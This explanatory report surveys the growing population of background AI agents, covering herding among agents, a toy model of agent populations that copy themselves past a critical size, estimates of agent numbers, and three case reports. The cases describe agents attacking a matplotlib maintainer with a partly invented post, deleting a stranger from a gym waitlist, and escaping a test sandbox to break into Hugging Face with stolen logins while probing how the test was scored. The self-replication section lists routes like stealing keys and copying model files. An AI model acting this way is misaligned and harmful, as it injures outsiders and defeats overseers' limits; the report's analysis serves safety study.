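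Much simpler software has already caused this kind of harm. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could intervene. In a 2025 essay, researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, put the cost of the 15-minute crash at about $1 trillion. They argue that making each agent safe isn't enough, because agents that each behave as intended can still cause harm together.

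A pile-on, in which many agents act against one person at about the same time, can start from a shared cause, such as a news story they all read, or build up as agents copy one another. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents that could see other agents' current recommendations moved away from their independent judgement about nine times as far as people had in a similar experiment with music downloads. When the display ranked the options by popularity, the agents moved about four times as far as people had. These ratios are rough because the people and the agents had different tasks. Models that reason before answering followed the crowd less than other models. If agents post complaints where other agents can read them, a small early cluster of complaints could grow into a pile-on that no operator asked for.

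Agents could in principle avoid crowding onto the same option by choosing at random. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested this in a game where the less popular of two options wins. In a pilot with 11 players, a single agent on the stronger of two Gemini models had a small advantage, but when six players used that model, they did worse than the rest because they tended to choose the same option. Giving each agent a private random number didn't restore the advantage, since few based their choice on it. Ballestero and colleagues had more success by telling a model to write a long list of answers, then pick one at random. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that agents competing for a limited resource coordinated no better than people or simple programs.

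### Populations that grow by themselves

So far this section has assumed a fixed number of agents. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) considers what happens if agents can add to their number without permission. An agent might steal the keys to someone's model account, break into a computer and install an open-weight model there, copy its own model's files to an outside server, or recruit existing agents, as happened when OpenAI's agents coordinated attacks on outside systems. The paper's model borrows from ecology, where a population grows if births outnumber deaths.

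A member of the population, which they call a unit, is an active AI system that can help to add more units. A copied file doesn't count until it runs and can take part, and a controlling agent with several helpers counts as one unit. The model uses five quantities:

- *N* is the number of units.
- τ (tau) is the average time that an attempt to add units takes.
- *q* is the probability that one unit's attempt succeeds.
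- κ (kappa) is the average number of units that a successful attempt adds.
- μ (mu) is the share of existing units lost in each interval of length τ, for instance because someone shuts them down or their budget runs out.

In the simplest version each unit works alone. During one interval, *N* units make *N* attempts, of which *qN* succeed and add κ*qN* units. Over the same interval the population loses μ*N* units. The net change is *N*(κ*q* − μ), so the growth rate is proportional to κ*q* − μ:

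τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*(κ*q* − μ).

The population holds steady when κ*q* = μ, so the threshold is *q* = μ/κ. If μ = 0.2 and κ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.4. At *q* = 0.3, every 100 units gain 15 and lose 20 in an interval, so the population shrinks. At *q* = 0.5, they gain 25 and lose 20, so it grows. For an initial population of 1,000 units, the equation gives about 7 units after 100 intervals at *q* = 0.3 and about 148,000 at *q* = 0.5.

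The starting size of such a population does not affect whether it grows, because additions and losses are both proportional to its size. However, the equation describes averages, so a population of three units could die out by chance even above the threshold. The equation also does not apply to ordinary background agents, whose number depends on people installing and abandoning them. Setting a realistic value for *q* requires tests of whether agents can copy themselves, and setting one for μ requires knowing how quickly defenders find and remove the copies.

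### How collaboration creates a critical size

If units work together, a larger population may succeed more often. Crawley and Tanaka replace *q* with *p*(*N*), the probability that a joint attempt by all *N* units succeeds. A success then adds κ*N* units, as if every unit could use the same discovery. The population grows when *p*(*N*) is above μ/κ.

They picture an attempt as a search through branching possibilities. Each further step of depth solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved, but multiplies the number of branches to explore. More units can explore more branches and share what they find, so success rises with population size, though with diminishing returns. If a test with *N*₀ units measured a success rate of *p*₀, the model gives

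*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−β).

Here β (beta) measures how much collaboration helps. Doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting *p*(*N*) equal to μ/κ and solving for *N* gives the critical size:

*N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In the paper's example, a laboratory tests 16 units and finds that they succeed 10% of the time. Growth requires a 20% success rate, for example, if μ = 0.2 and κ = 1. With β = 0.035, each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by only 2.4%. The critical size is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. A population of 400 would die out and one of 500 would grow, although no individual unit is more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

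The result is extremely sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069 depending on how much the model reasoned. In the example, those two values give critical sizes of about 1,780 and 88, respectively. The test didn't measure whether agents can add units, and each fit uses only three data points. The same sensitivity could help defenders. If they removed units 50% faster, so that growth required a success rate of 30%, the critical size in the example would rise from 463 to about 21,000.

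Continued growth depends on several assumptions. One is that the share of units lost, μ, stays constant, but it may rise with *N* because a larger population may be easier to notice. In the earlier example with κ = 0.5 and *q* = 0.5, growth stops once μ reaches 0.25. Another assumption is that poorly protected computers and stolen keys don't become scarce. As agents use them up, each success adds fewer units, and in the same example, with μ unchanged, growth stops once κ falls to 0.4. If κ is no greater than μ, the population can't grow even when every attempt succeeds.

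Collaboration may also stop helping as a population grows. In one version of Crawley and Tanaka's model, extra units eventually add nothing because they all depend on one shared channel. With plausible-looking numbers, the critical size rises from 463 to about 550, but if β is below about 0.026, there is no critical size and every population declines. In another version, coordination becomes such a burden that large populations do worse than medium ones. Populations can then grow only between about 761 and 2,610 units, so one that started growing would level off near the upper figure. Crawley and Tanaka describe the whole model as a toy theory and don't claim that any existing population is near a threshold.

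### Enlarging populations step by step

They conclude that a safe result with a few agents doesn't establish that many agents are safe. They propose that developers run gradually larger populations in controlled environments, measure how the success rate changes with size, estimate the critical size, and keep real deployments below it. They call this population pacing, and the testing ecological red teaming. Each new generation of models would need a new estimate, because more capable agents lower the critical size. They want testing to catch up with the number of agents developers can already run. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results for teams of agents on security-related tasks stop at 16.

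The proposal makes sense even if the formula is wrong, because measuring success at 16, 64 and 256 agents would show whether collaboration helps at all. Finding the threshold accurately would be much harder. In the example, success rises only from 10% with 16 units to about 18% with 256, and growth begins at 20%. Measuring a rate of 18% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 1,500 attempts, each with 256 agents. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that such tests are expensive.

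Pacing also requires someone who controls how many agents run. A laboratory can decide to run 400 agents instead of 500, but a million people who install agents at home don't decide the total together. No one's plan accounts for an agent on a stolen computer.

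## Measurements: how many agents run, and how many could

The number of background agents is unknown because nobody has to register them. Researchers and companies instead count things that are easier to observe, such as control pages on the internet, accounts, downloads and web requests. Their totals can differ by a factor of ten or more, often because they measured different things.

### Why there is no census

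Agents are hard to count partly because definitions of an agent are "nebulous and differ across fields", according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The index covers only products that can make at least three tool calls on their own, change things on a computer, and handle loosely specified tasks. Of 95 candidates, 30 met these criteria and further tests of importance and availability. Nearly all of the 30 run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so even a very large number of agents may rely on only a few models to make their choices.

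A looser definition gives a very different number. VentureBeat reports that the security company CrowdStrike detects about 160 million instances of AI applications on its customers' machines, but that total includes ChatGPT and Copilot as well as OpenClaw. Neither figure measures how many agents are running, because the index counts products and CrowdStrike counts copies of software.

One task can also start many agents. If an agent hands parts of a job to ten helpers that finish within minutes, an observer could count one agent, as Crawley and Tanaka would, or eleven.

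The number of agents installed can be many times the number working at any moment. An installed agent may be doing nothing. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told VentureBeat that organisations try out agents, lose interest and leave them running with their passwords and keys in place. Even an agent in regular use may work for only a minute in every half hour.

### Scanning the internet for OpenClaw

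By default, only the operator's own machine can reach OpenClaw's control page, but some operators put it on the public internet to use it from anywhere. Scanning companies find these pages by trying every public address and looking for a response typical of OpenClaw.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. The scanning company searched for control pages with either of the project's two earlier names in the title, so it would have missed any page that already had the new name.

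Other companies counted differently. Bitsight scanned the whole internet once a day and found more than 30,000 distinct OpenClaw installations between 27 January and 8 February, as Cruz reports in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. That total includes servers that people started and shut down within the period, so fewer were online on any one day. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, so counting addresses instead would have lowered its total by more than a quarter.

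The most widely repeated figure is much higher, at about 500,000 internet-facing installations in late March. Li and colleagues, who proposed the ASTELD scheme, report it and cite VentureBeat. VentureBeat's figure came from a Censys search that Maor ran during an interview on 24 March. Maor said the same check had shown 230,000 a week before and now showed "almost half a million". The article doesn't give the search terms.

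A week later, the security blog CyberDesserts searched Censys again and published its query. Its post *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports 63,070 installations on 31 March, counting only those that had responded to a very recent scan. The two searches probably counted different things, since otherwise seven out of eight exposed installations would have disappeared within a week. A broad search might, for example, include old records or count several services on one machine. CyberDesserts notes that results from two scanning methods can differ by a factor of 1,000 on the same day.

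| Date in 2026 | Who searched | Exposed installations |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | over 30,000 in total |
| February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214, later 135,000 |
| 24 March | Maor, using Censys | almost 500,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts, using Censys | 63,070 |
| October report | Censys | under 57,000 |

The last row is inferred from Hinton (2026), *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical*, which reports that Censys found 113,926 exposed servers running n8n, a program for automating office tasks, more than twice the number for OpenClaw. The lower March figure fits the counts before and after it much better than the figure of half a million does.

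Even an accurate scan is a poor measure of the total number of installations, because it misses every one that keeps the default setting and every one that the operator reaches through a private connection. CyberDesserts attributes the fall from 135,000 partly to operators who closed off the control page after security warnings, and their agents may well have kept running. A scan can also overstate activity, because a control page responds whether or not its agent has any work.

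Li and colleagues also give a figure of more than three million monthly users for April, which comes from websites that collect statistics and is hard to check. If it is right, the scan at the end of March found about one installation for every 50 users. The same list gives more than 500,000 "running instances", about the same as its number of internet-facing instances. Both numbers can be right only if nearly every operator exposes the control page, which is unlikely because the default is to hide it.

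Scans for specialised tools have the same limits. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports about 4,200 exposed copies of 15 programs that let AI agents look for and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The total had been just under 3,700 the day before, and most of the increase came from one program whose count tripled overnight. The total includes some copies run by security teams to test their own systems, and it misses careful criminals, who would not leave a control page open to the public.

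### Accounts and model use

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026, and most of its members run on OpenClaw. Within days it had about 1.5 million registered agents. In February, researchers at the security company Wiz found an exposed database showing that 17,000 people owned these agents, an average of about 88 each. By June the site listed nearly 2.9 million registered agents and described 206,839 of them (7%) as human-verified.

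Registering an account on Moltbook costs almost nothing, and the account remains after its agent stops. Not every post comes from an agent acting alone, either. A Wired journalist joined by copying the commands that agents use, and CNBC reported that people appeared to be directing individual posts and comments. Registrations are therefore poor evidence of how many agents act on their own, though they are good evidence that one person can create a great many agent accounts.

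Records of token use don't count abandoned accounts, since an inactive agent uses no tokens. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access models from many companies, keeps such records. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) reports an analysis of them in which programming accounted for 58% of tokens. The records exclude requests sent directly to a provider or to a model on the operator's own computer.

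The number of agents is also hard to estimate from token counts. If an idle agent uses 96,000 to 4.8 million tokens a day, as estimated earlier, a trillion tokens would cover one day of checks for about 10 million agents at the lowest usage or 208,000 at the highest. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenClaw installations had processed trillions of tokens by April, which is compatible with almost any plausible number of agents.

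### Web traffic

Bots, programs that request web pages without a person at the browser, now make more than half of page requests by some measures. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, put their share at 57.5% in June 2026 and said this was when bots overtook people. Thales, a French technology group, puts the share at 53% for 2026 but dates the crossover to 2023. No company can observe the whole web, and there is no standard way to measure bot traffic.

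Most bots are not AI agents in the sense used here. They include programs that copy pages for search engines, price comparison or training language models. The security company HUMAN Security found that training crawlers made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, which leaves less than a third for agents and all other AI programs. It also found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown about 80-fold in a year (7,851%). Traffic can grow that fast only from a small starting point, and the growth rate doesn't show how much agent traffic there is now.

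Detection systems recognise a program that identifies itself or behaves in a known way, so an agent that operates an ordinary browser can pass for a person. Osmonbekov also mentions research at the University of Bamberg in which such systems made the opposite error, obstructing 7 to 15% of real traffic. The number of page requests also isn't the number of agents, since one agent may open hundreds of pages for a task that a person would finish after five.

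### What agents can do with their tools

Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, studied the tools that people build for agents rather than the agents themselves. Many agents connect to outside services through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. A developer can let agents use a calendar or a bank account by publishing a small program, called an MCP server, that offers one or more tools. Stein collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 from GitHub and from Smithery, a directory of MCP servers.

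An automated classifier sorted the tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. To estimate use, Stein added download counts from two large software libraries. The counts covered 3,854 servers with 42,498 tools, or about a quarter of the collection.

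Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the period. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, also reports a rise, but from 24%. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools of this kind, which work in open settings such as the web, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 95% of those downloads were action tools.

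An agent's tools affect who picks its targets. A tool that only moves money between its owner's two accounts limits whom the agent can affect, while an agent that controls a browser can act on anyone with a web page or a contact form. The institute also counted 46 servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later, many of them for cryptocurrency.

But 65% is a share of downloads, not of agents or their actions. Stein could not observe whether anyone used a tool after downloading it, and automated systems often download the same software repeatedly. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads. An agent that edits its owner's code is using an action tool, but it usually affects nobody else. The study also misses tools that come with an agent or through another channel. For example, OpenClaw's add-ons come mainly from its own marketplace, according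 to Li and colleagues.

The institute also found signs of AI assistance in 55% of the MCP servers created in January 2026, compared with 6% a year earlier. If agents can write their own connections to new services, the number of tools no longer depends on how many programmers are available to build them.

### Forecasts

Industry forecasts reach a billion agents or more. The companies that publish these forecasts tend to sell agents, the computing power to run them, or advice about them, so they have an interest in large numbers. The forecasts also depend on what counts as an agent. If a software company adds one to an email program with a billion users, the total could rise by a billion, even if few people use it.

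Figures for businesses have similar problems. Li and colleagues cite a projection by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications would include agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, 62% said they were at least experimenting with agents, but a company could say so after a single trial. Staufer and colleagues, who cite the survey, warn that such figures are prone to "conflicts of interest and hype".

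An interested party's forecast can also be too low. In March 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, predicted that bots would not pass the halfway mark until the end of 2027. They passed it three months later, by the company's own measure.

### How many agents the hardware could run

The chips that run agents' models limit how many agents can run at once. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark for measuring this limit. It replays recorded sessions of coding agents, each up to 200 turns long, on a system running the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and adds simultaneous agents until the service becomes too slow. At the most relaxed setting, at least 75% of requests must produce at least 20 tokens a second, and 95% must start producing output within 10 seconds.

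Artificial Analysis measures the number of agents per megawatt of electricity that the AI chips draw. The results depend heavily on the chip, the required speed and the software, and Artificial Analysis expects them to improve. The calculation here assumes a round 10,000 agents per megawatt, which is not one of the benchmark's results. That equals ten simultaneous agents on a chip that draws one kilowatt.

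The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the power of its computing equipment at 946 megawatts in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The benchmark counts only the AI chips and their memory, so some of that power has to come off for other processors and networking. If the chips draw two-thirds of it, the calculation is:

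946 MW × 2/3 ≈ 630 MW of AI chips

630 MW × 10,000 agents per MW = 6.3 million agents

For the whole world, suppose that AI computing equipment draws 30,000 megawatts, about 32 times as much as Colossus 2:

30,000 MW × 2/3 = 20,000 MW of AI chips

20,000 MW × 10,000 agents per MW = 200 million agents

This ceiling assumes that every AI chip runs agents and none are used for training models or answering chatbot users. It would be lower with older chips, which support fewer agents per megawatt, and higher with smaller models. The estimate leaves out models on home computers.

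The ceiling of 200 million applies to agents working at the same moment. If each agent wakes every half hour and works for one minute, 30 agents can share the capacity that one continuously working agent needs. A billion of them would need capacity for about 33 million at once, a sixth of the ceiling. The hardware therefore doesn't rule out a billion installed agents if most are idle most of the time. Their half-hourly checks would cost up to $320 million a day at DeepSeek's peak price, even with a fresh session each time, so money may be a tighter limit than chips.

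The number of agents that all AI chips sold to date could run is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates that it grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Newer chips account for much of the increase. At that pace, the number would grow tenfold in about 18 months, but Epoch expects growth to slow.

### From agents to decisions

The harm agents do to outsiders depends less on how many agents there are than on how many times they pick someone to act on. Artificial Analysis reports that a coding agent often outputs only a few hundred tokens in one turn. At 20 tokens a second, 400 tokens take 20 seconds. If the model takes another 10 seconds to start, a turn takes half a minute, so an agent that never stops could take 2,880 turns a day.

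Most turns don't involve choosing a target outside the operator's own files and accounts. Suppose that one in 100 does, and that a tenth of the world's AI chips are running agents at any time. Then 20 million agents would take 57.6 billion turns a day and choose an outside target about 580 million times. If agents used all of the chips, they would make 5.8 billion of these decisions a day. In the earlier example, a million agents made 100 million decisions a day. Under these assumptions, that many decisions would require about 3.5 million agents working without a break, or a little over half of Colossus 2.

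Every input is uncertain. The table shows how the estimate of 580 million changes when one input varies and the others stay the same. The ranges are judgements, not measurements.

| Input | Range | Decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the world's AI chips | 15,000 to 30,000 MW | 430 million to 860 million |
| Agents per megawatt | 3,000 to 30,000 | 170 million to 1.7 billion |
| Share of chips running agents | 3% to 30% | 170 million to 1.7 billion |
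| Turns a day for each working agent | 1,000 to 5,000 | 200 million to 1 billion |
| Share of turns that pick an outside target | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 | 58 million to 5.8 billion |

The last input, the share of turns that affect outsiders, matters most because it has the widest range. Better benchmarks and surveys of data centres can narrow the ranges of the other inputs, but this one depends on what people ask their agents to do. A coding agent may take thousands of turns without touching anyone else's account, while an agent that answers strangers on social media may pick a new target every few turns. Stein's download figures suggest that coding is much more common, which would put the true share towards the low end. Even at one turn in 1,000, agents would make about 58 million decisions a day that affect outsiders.

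## Case reports: ordinary tasks that led agents to targets nobody named

Agents' choices of target almost never leave a public record. Three exceptions date from 2026. An agent that was supposed to fix bugs attacked a volunteer, an agent that booked gym classes removed a stranger from a queue, and agents taking a hacking test broke into an outside company. A well-documented case can show how a target was chosen, which a count of agents can't, but it is hard to establish that no person chose it.

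### MJ Rathbun and the matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free library that Python programmers use to draw charts, and Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain it. In February 2026 a GitHub account named MJ Rathbun sent the project a change meant to speed up some of its code. Shambaugh recognised the account as an AI agent and turned the change down. He gives two reasons in his series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners, spending longer writing it up than the fix would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to accept from anyone.

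The agent looked into Shambaugh's background and published a partly made-up attack of about 1,100 words on its own blog to shame him into accepting the code. It posted the link in the discussion of the rejected change. The agent later apologized, but the attack stayed online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then had to retract an article about the affair because it included quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented.

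The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator told the agent to find bugs in science-related open-source projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The agent was also told to set up and manage its own timed reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions of itself, finding new projects and answering comments. The operator asked it to blog often about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of the messages.

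After that the operator wrote little, mostly "five to ten word replies". When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. The only response the operator recalls giving to the complaints that followed was "you should act more professional".

The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. As a result, no provider is likely to have a complete log that could be used to determine who ordered what.

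MJ Rathbun's persona file opened with a statement that the agent was important, along with the line "Your a scientific programming God!" It also contained instructions not to stand down when right, to push back against people who tried to intimidate the agent, and to champion free speech. The one firm rule was to be decent and keep private things private, and everything else was "fair game". The file contained no order to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training. It did include an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file. According to Shambaugh, the operator doesn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added, or whether the agent wrote them.

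The agent ran for another six days after publishing the attack, sending code to other projects and blogging about the experience. The operator has not explained why it kept running. The account became inactive around the time Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent acted without anyone instructing, reviewing or approving the post, a 20% chance that the operator ordered it or expected it and approved, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. The best evidence against a human impostor is the account's activity, which Shambaugh plotted from GitHub's public data. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. The agent's posts also came too fast for a person to have researched and written them, and their style differs from the operator's misspelt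 and rambling statement.

This does little to rule out an order from the operator. One short message at any time in those eight hours would have been enough, and it would have left no trace on GitHub. The operator is anonymous, had reason to play down any involvement, and has released no logs. One sentence of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", though the context suggests a missing "not". Within two hours of the story spreading, somebody launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent. That would give a motive for staging the incident, but Shambaugh thinks opportunists are the more likely explanation. He also points out that an operator who wanted to stir up trouble would probably not have let the agent apologise and then leave everyone else alone.

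The 75% figure seems reasonable, but it is one careful victim's judgement. It also covers both the possibility that the operator wrote a combative persona and ignored the result, and the possibility that the agent drifted into that persona by editing its own file. Shambaugh suspects a mixture of the two.

### The gym waiting list

In the gym case, the operator was present and talking to his agent. *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class* (Tidy, 2026) reports that Andrew Bird, from Melbourne, calls booking his classes a "chore". Bird is head of AI at the software company Affinda, according to Men's Fitness. He asked the agent to book him into popular morning classes at his gym, and it soon reported that it could reserve places weeks earlier than the gym allowed.

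Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top, according to an ABC News (Australia) report quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026). Granting this second request meant putting him ahead of three other people. Bird had phrased it as a question, but the agent tried to do it. It cancelled the first person's place on the list, told Bird that this had been a test, and reported that he was now third. When he asked it to undo the cancellation, it replied that it couldn't add the person back.

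The gym's software checked whether a user could book or join a waiting list but did not check cancellations, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. A person with the right skills could have done the same thing at any time, but most members would never have looked for the gap, and Bird probably would not have spent an evening on it for a place in a class.

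On the available evidence, Bird's agent chose the stranger it harmed while pursuing an aim he had given it. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, described the removal as something "the user didn't explicitly approve", but the agency relied on ABC's report, so its notice isn't a second source. Information Age's report also relies on what Bird told ABC. The public account comes mainly from Bird, through his interviews, his blog and the messages he shared. His employer sells AI products, but a hoax seems unlikely because the story makes his assistant look dangerous and him look careless.

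### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent is given software with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag.

Staff from the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents were told they could use only the specified flaw and that any other method would count as a failure.

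Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken through the specified flaw. The 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company had started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some that got stuck found weaknesses in an internal service that supplied them with software. They used the service to reach the internet and leave messages that other agents could read.

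About 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board. The agent that had started it was working on an impossible task. On the morning of 9 July, it came across a restricted Hugging Face dataset with records of another model's attempts at a similar test, and asked on the board whether anyone had a login. A second agent found working logins that their owners had left exposed on the internet, and posted them the next day. Early on 11 July, the second agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. According to METR, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Roughly 700 agents took part in all.

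Accounts of the motive differ. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and went there to steal them. METR, which had far more of the agents' written reasoning, concluded that most were trying to find out how the test was scored. These agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject any flag not obtained through the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and OpenAI said the attack brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

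The agents also reached outsiders besides Hugging Face. On 9 July, an agent took control of an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was using to run the similar test. The agent was looking for solutions, since an earlier run there might have solved its task. It found nothing useful, but the agents used the application as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. They also used exposed logins to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI says they read data in two of the accounts, stored data in a third, and relayed traffic through the fourth.

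The records include the agents' reasoning as they changed targets. One wrote that the attack was arguably unauthorised and might fall outside its intended scope, then noted that the goal was still a solution. Another held back, writing that its instructions were to "exploit target, not external HF" and that it should do no unauthorised harm to real systems. When a third posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the second agent treated this as permission and carried on. Some agents read the board and refused to take part, one of them calling the attack "clearly unethical".

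A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and told law enforcement. Its investigators counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's own security alert came only on 19 July. OpenAI connected the alert to the break-in a day later and said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

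The evidence that no person chose the target is much stronger for Hugging Face than in the other two cases. METR read the instructions and had about 1,300 transcripts from agents that were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many of the transcripts had gaps, so they captured a little over 90% of what agents did there. But OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential material. There was also so much material that METR left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR warns that the model's summaries may have been too charitable. Such errors could change the account of who led whom, but they are unlikely to hide a human order to attack Hugging Face, because that order would have had to reach hundreds of agents without appearing in their transcripts.

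### The wiki and other sites

In September 2026 Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Their task was to find information on the web, and unlike the agents in the Hugging Face break-in, they had permission to go online. According to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the wiki activity was unrelated to that break-in.

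Volunteer researchers soon found traces of the agents on at least a dozen more sites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, leaving links to help one another. They requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. They also collected access keys that strangers had left exposed and used them to get crime figures from a public FBI database faster than its limits on automated users allowed.

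Outsiders attributed most of this activity to OpenAI based on traces left on the sites, and no transcripts are public, so the evidence is weaker than in the Hugging Face case. The harm was also slight. No confidential data leaked from the FBI database, which exists to publish crime figures. But these incidents are closer to what a large population of background agents might do every day. The agents had permission to browse, their questions were ordinary, and the harm fell on a schoolteacher and a university web server.

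### How far the agents strayed from their instructions

The four levels of target selection from the first section apply to each act separately, so an agent can start a job at one level and finish it at another.

| Case | What the operator asked for | Level | Whom the agent acted on | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | Bug fixes for scientific software projects | 2 | The maintainer who rejected its code | 4 |
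| Gym booking | A class at the operator's own gym | 1 | The stranger first in the queue | 4 |
| Hugging Face | Use of one named flaw in one named program | 1 | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and four account holders | 4 |
| German wiki | Information from anywhere on the web | 3 | The wiki and whoever looked after it | 4 |

Putting MJ Rathbun at level four assumes that Shambaugh's 75% is right. If the operator ordered the attack, the case belongs at level one. The case is also borderline because the agent had a proper reason to deal with Shambaugh. Its operator could have said beforehand that it would write to maintainers, but would presumably have denied that it would attack any of them. The gym case is borderline too, as the first section explained, because the stranger stood in the way of what Bird had asked for.

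The test agents had the narrowest instructions, yet they strayed furthest from their target. In all three main cases, the agent changed targets after meeting an obstacle: a rejected contribution, a full class or an unsolvable problem. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) draws the same connection between the gym and Hugging Face cases, in which people set the objective and the agents improvised the means. To work out whom an agent might affect, an operator should therefore consider who could stand in the way of its task, as well as whom the instructions mention.

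The Hugging Face case also shows how separate agents can converge on one target. One agent focused on the site, another found a way in, and within hours most of the agents on the board were working on the same target. About 95% of the attackers ran on a single model, and all of them read the same messages, a combination identified as a risk in the theory of correlated choices. But the agents also had the same kind of task and the same reason to seek the scoring rules, which a million agents working for a million different people would not.

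### Did the agent choose, or did the person?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that agents cause more harm as they get better at pursuing their objectives. An objective leaves out most of what people care about, and a more capable agent finds more ways to reach it at the expense of what was left out. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says instead that the systems in such incidents did what they were asked, and that the human decisions are what matter.

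The gym case fits Russell's argument well. An agent too weak to find the hole in the booking system would have told Bird that he was still fourth, and nobody would have lost a place. The Hugging Face case fits in part. The agents that did most of the damage spent the most effort on reasoning, and OpenAI found that some tried riskier methods as that effort grew. But they were also wrong about their objective. They already had flags that would have earned full marks, so an agent that understood the scoring better would have cheated quietly and left Hugging Face alone. The MJ Rathbun case fits less well, because the agent needed very little skill to write an insulting blog post, and the post didn't get its code accepted.

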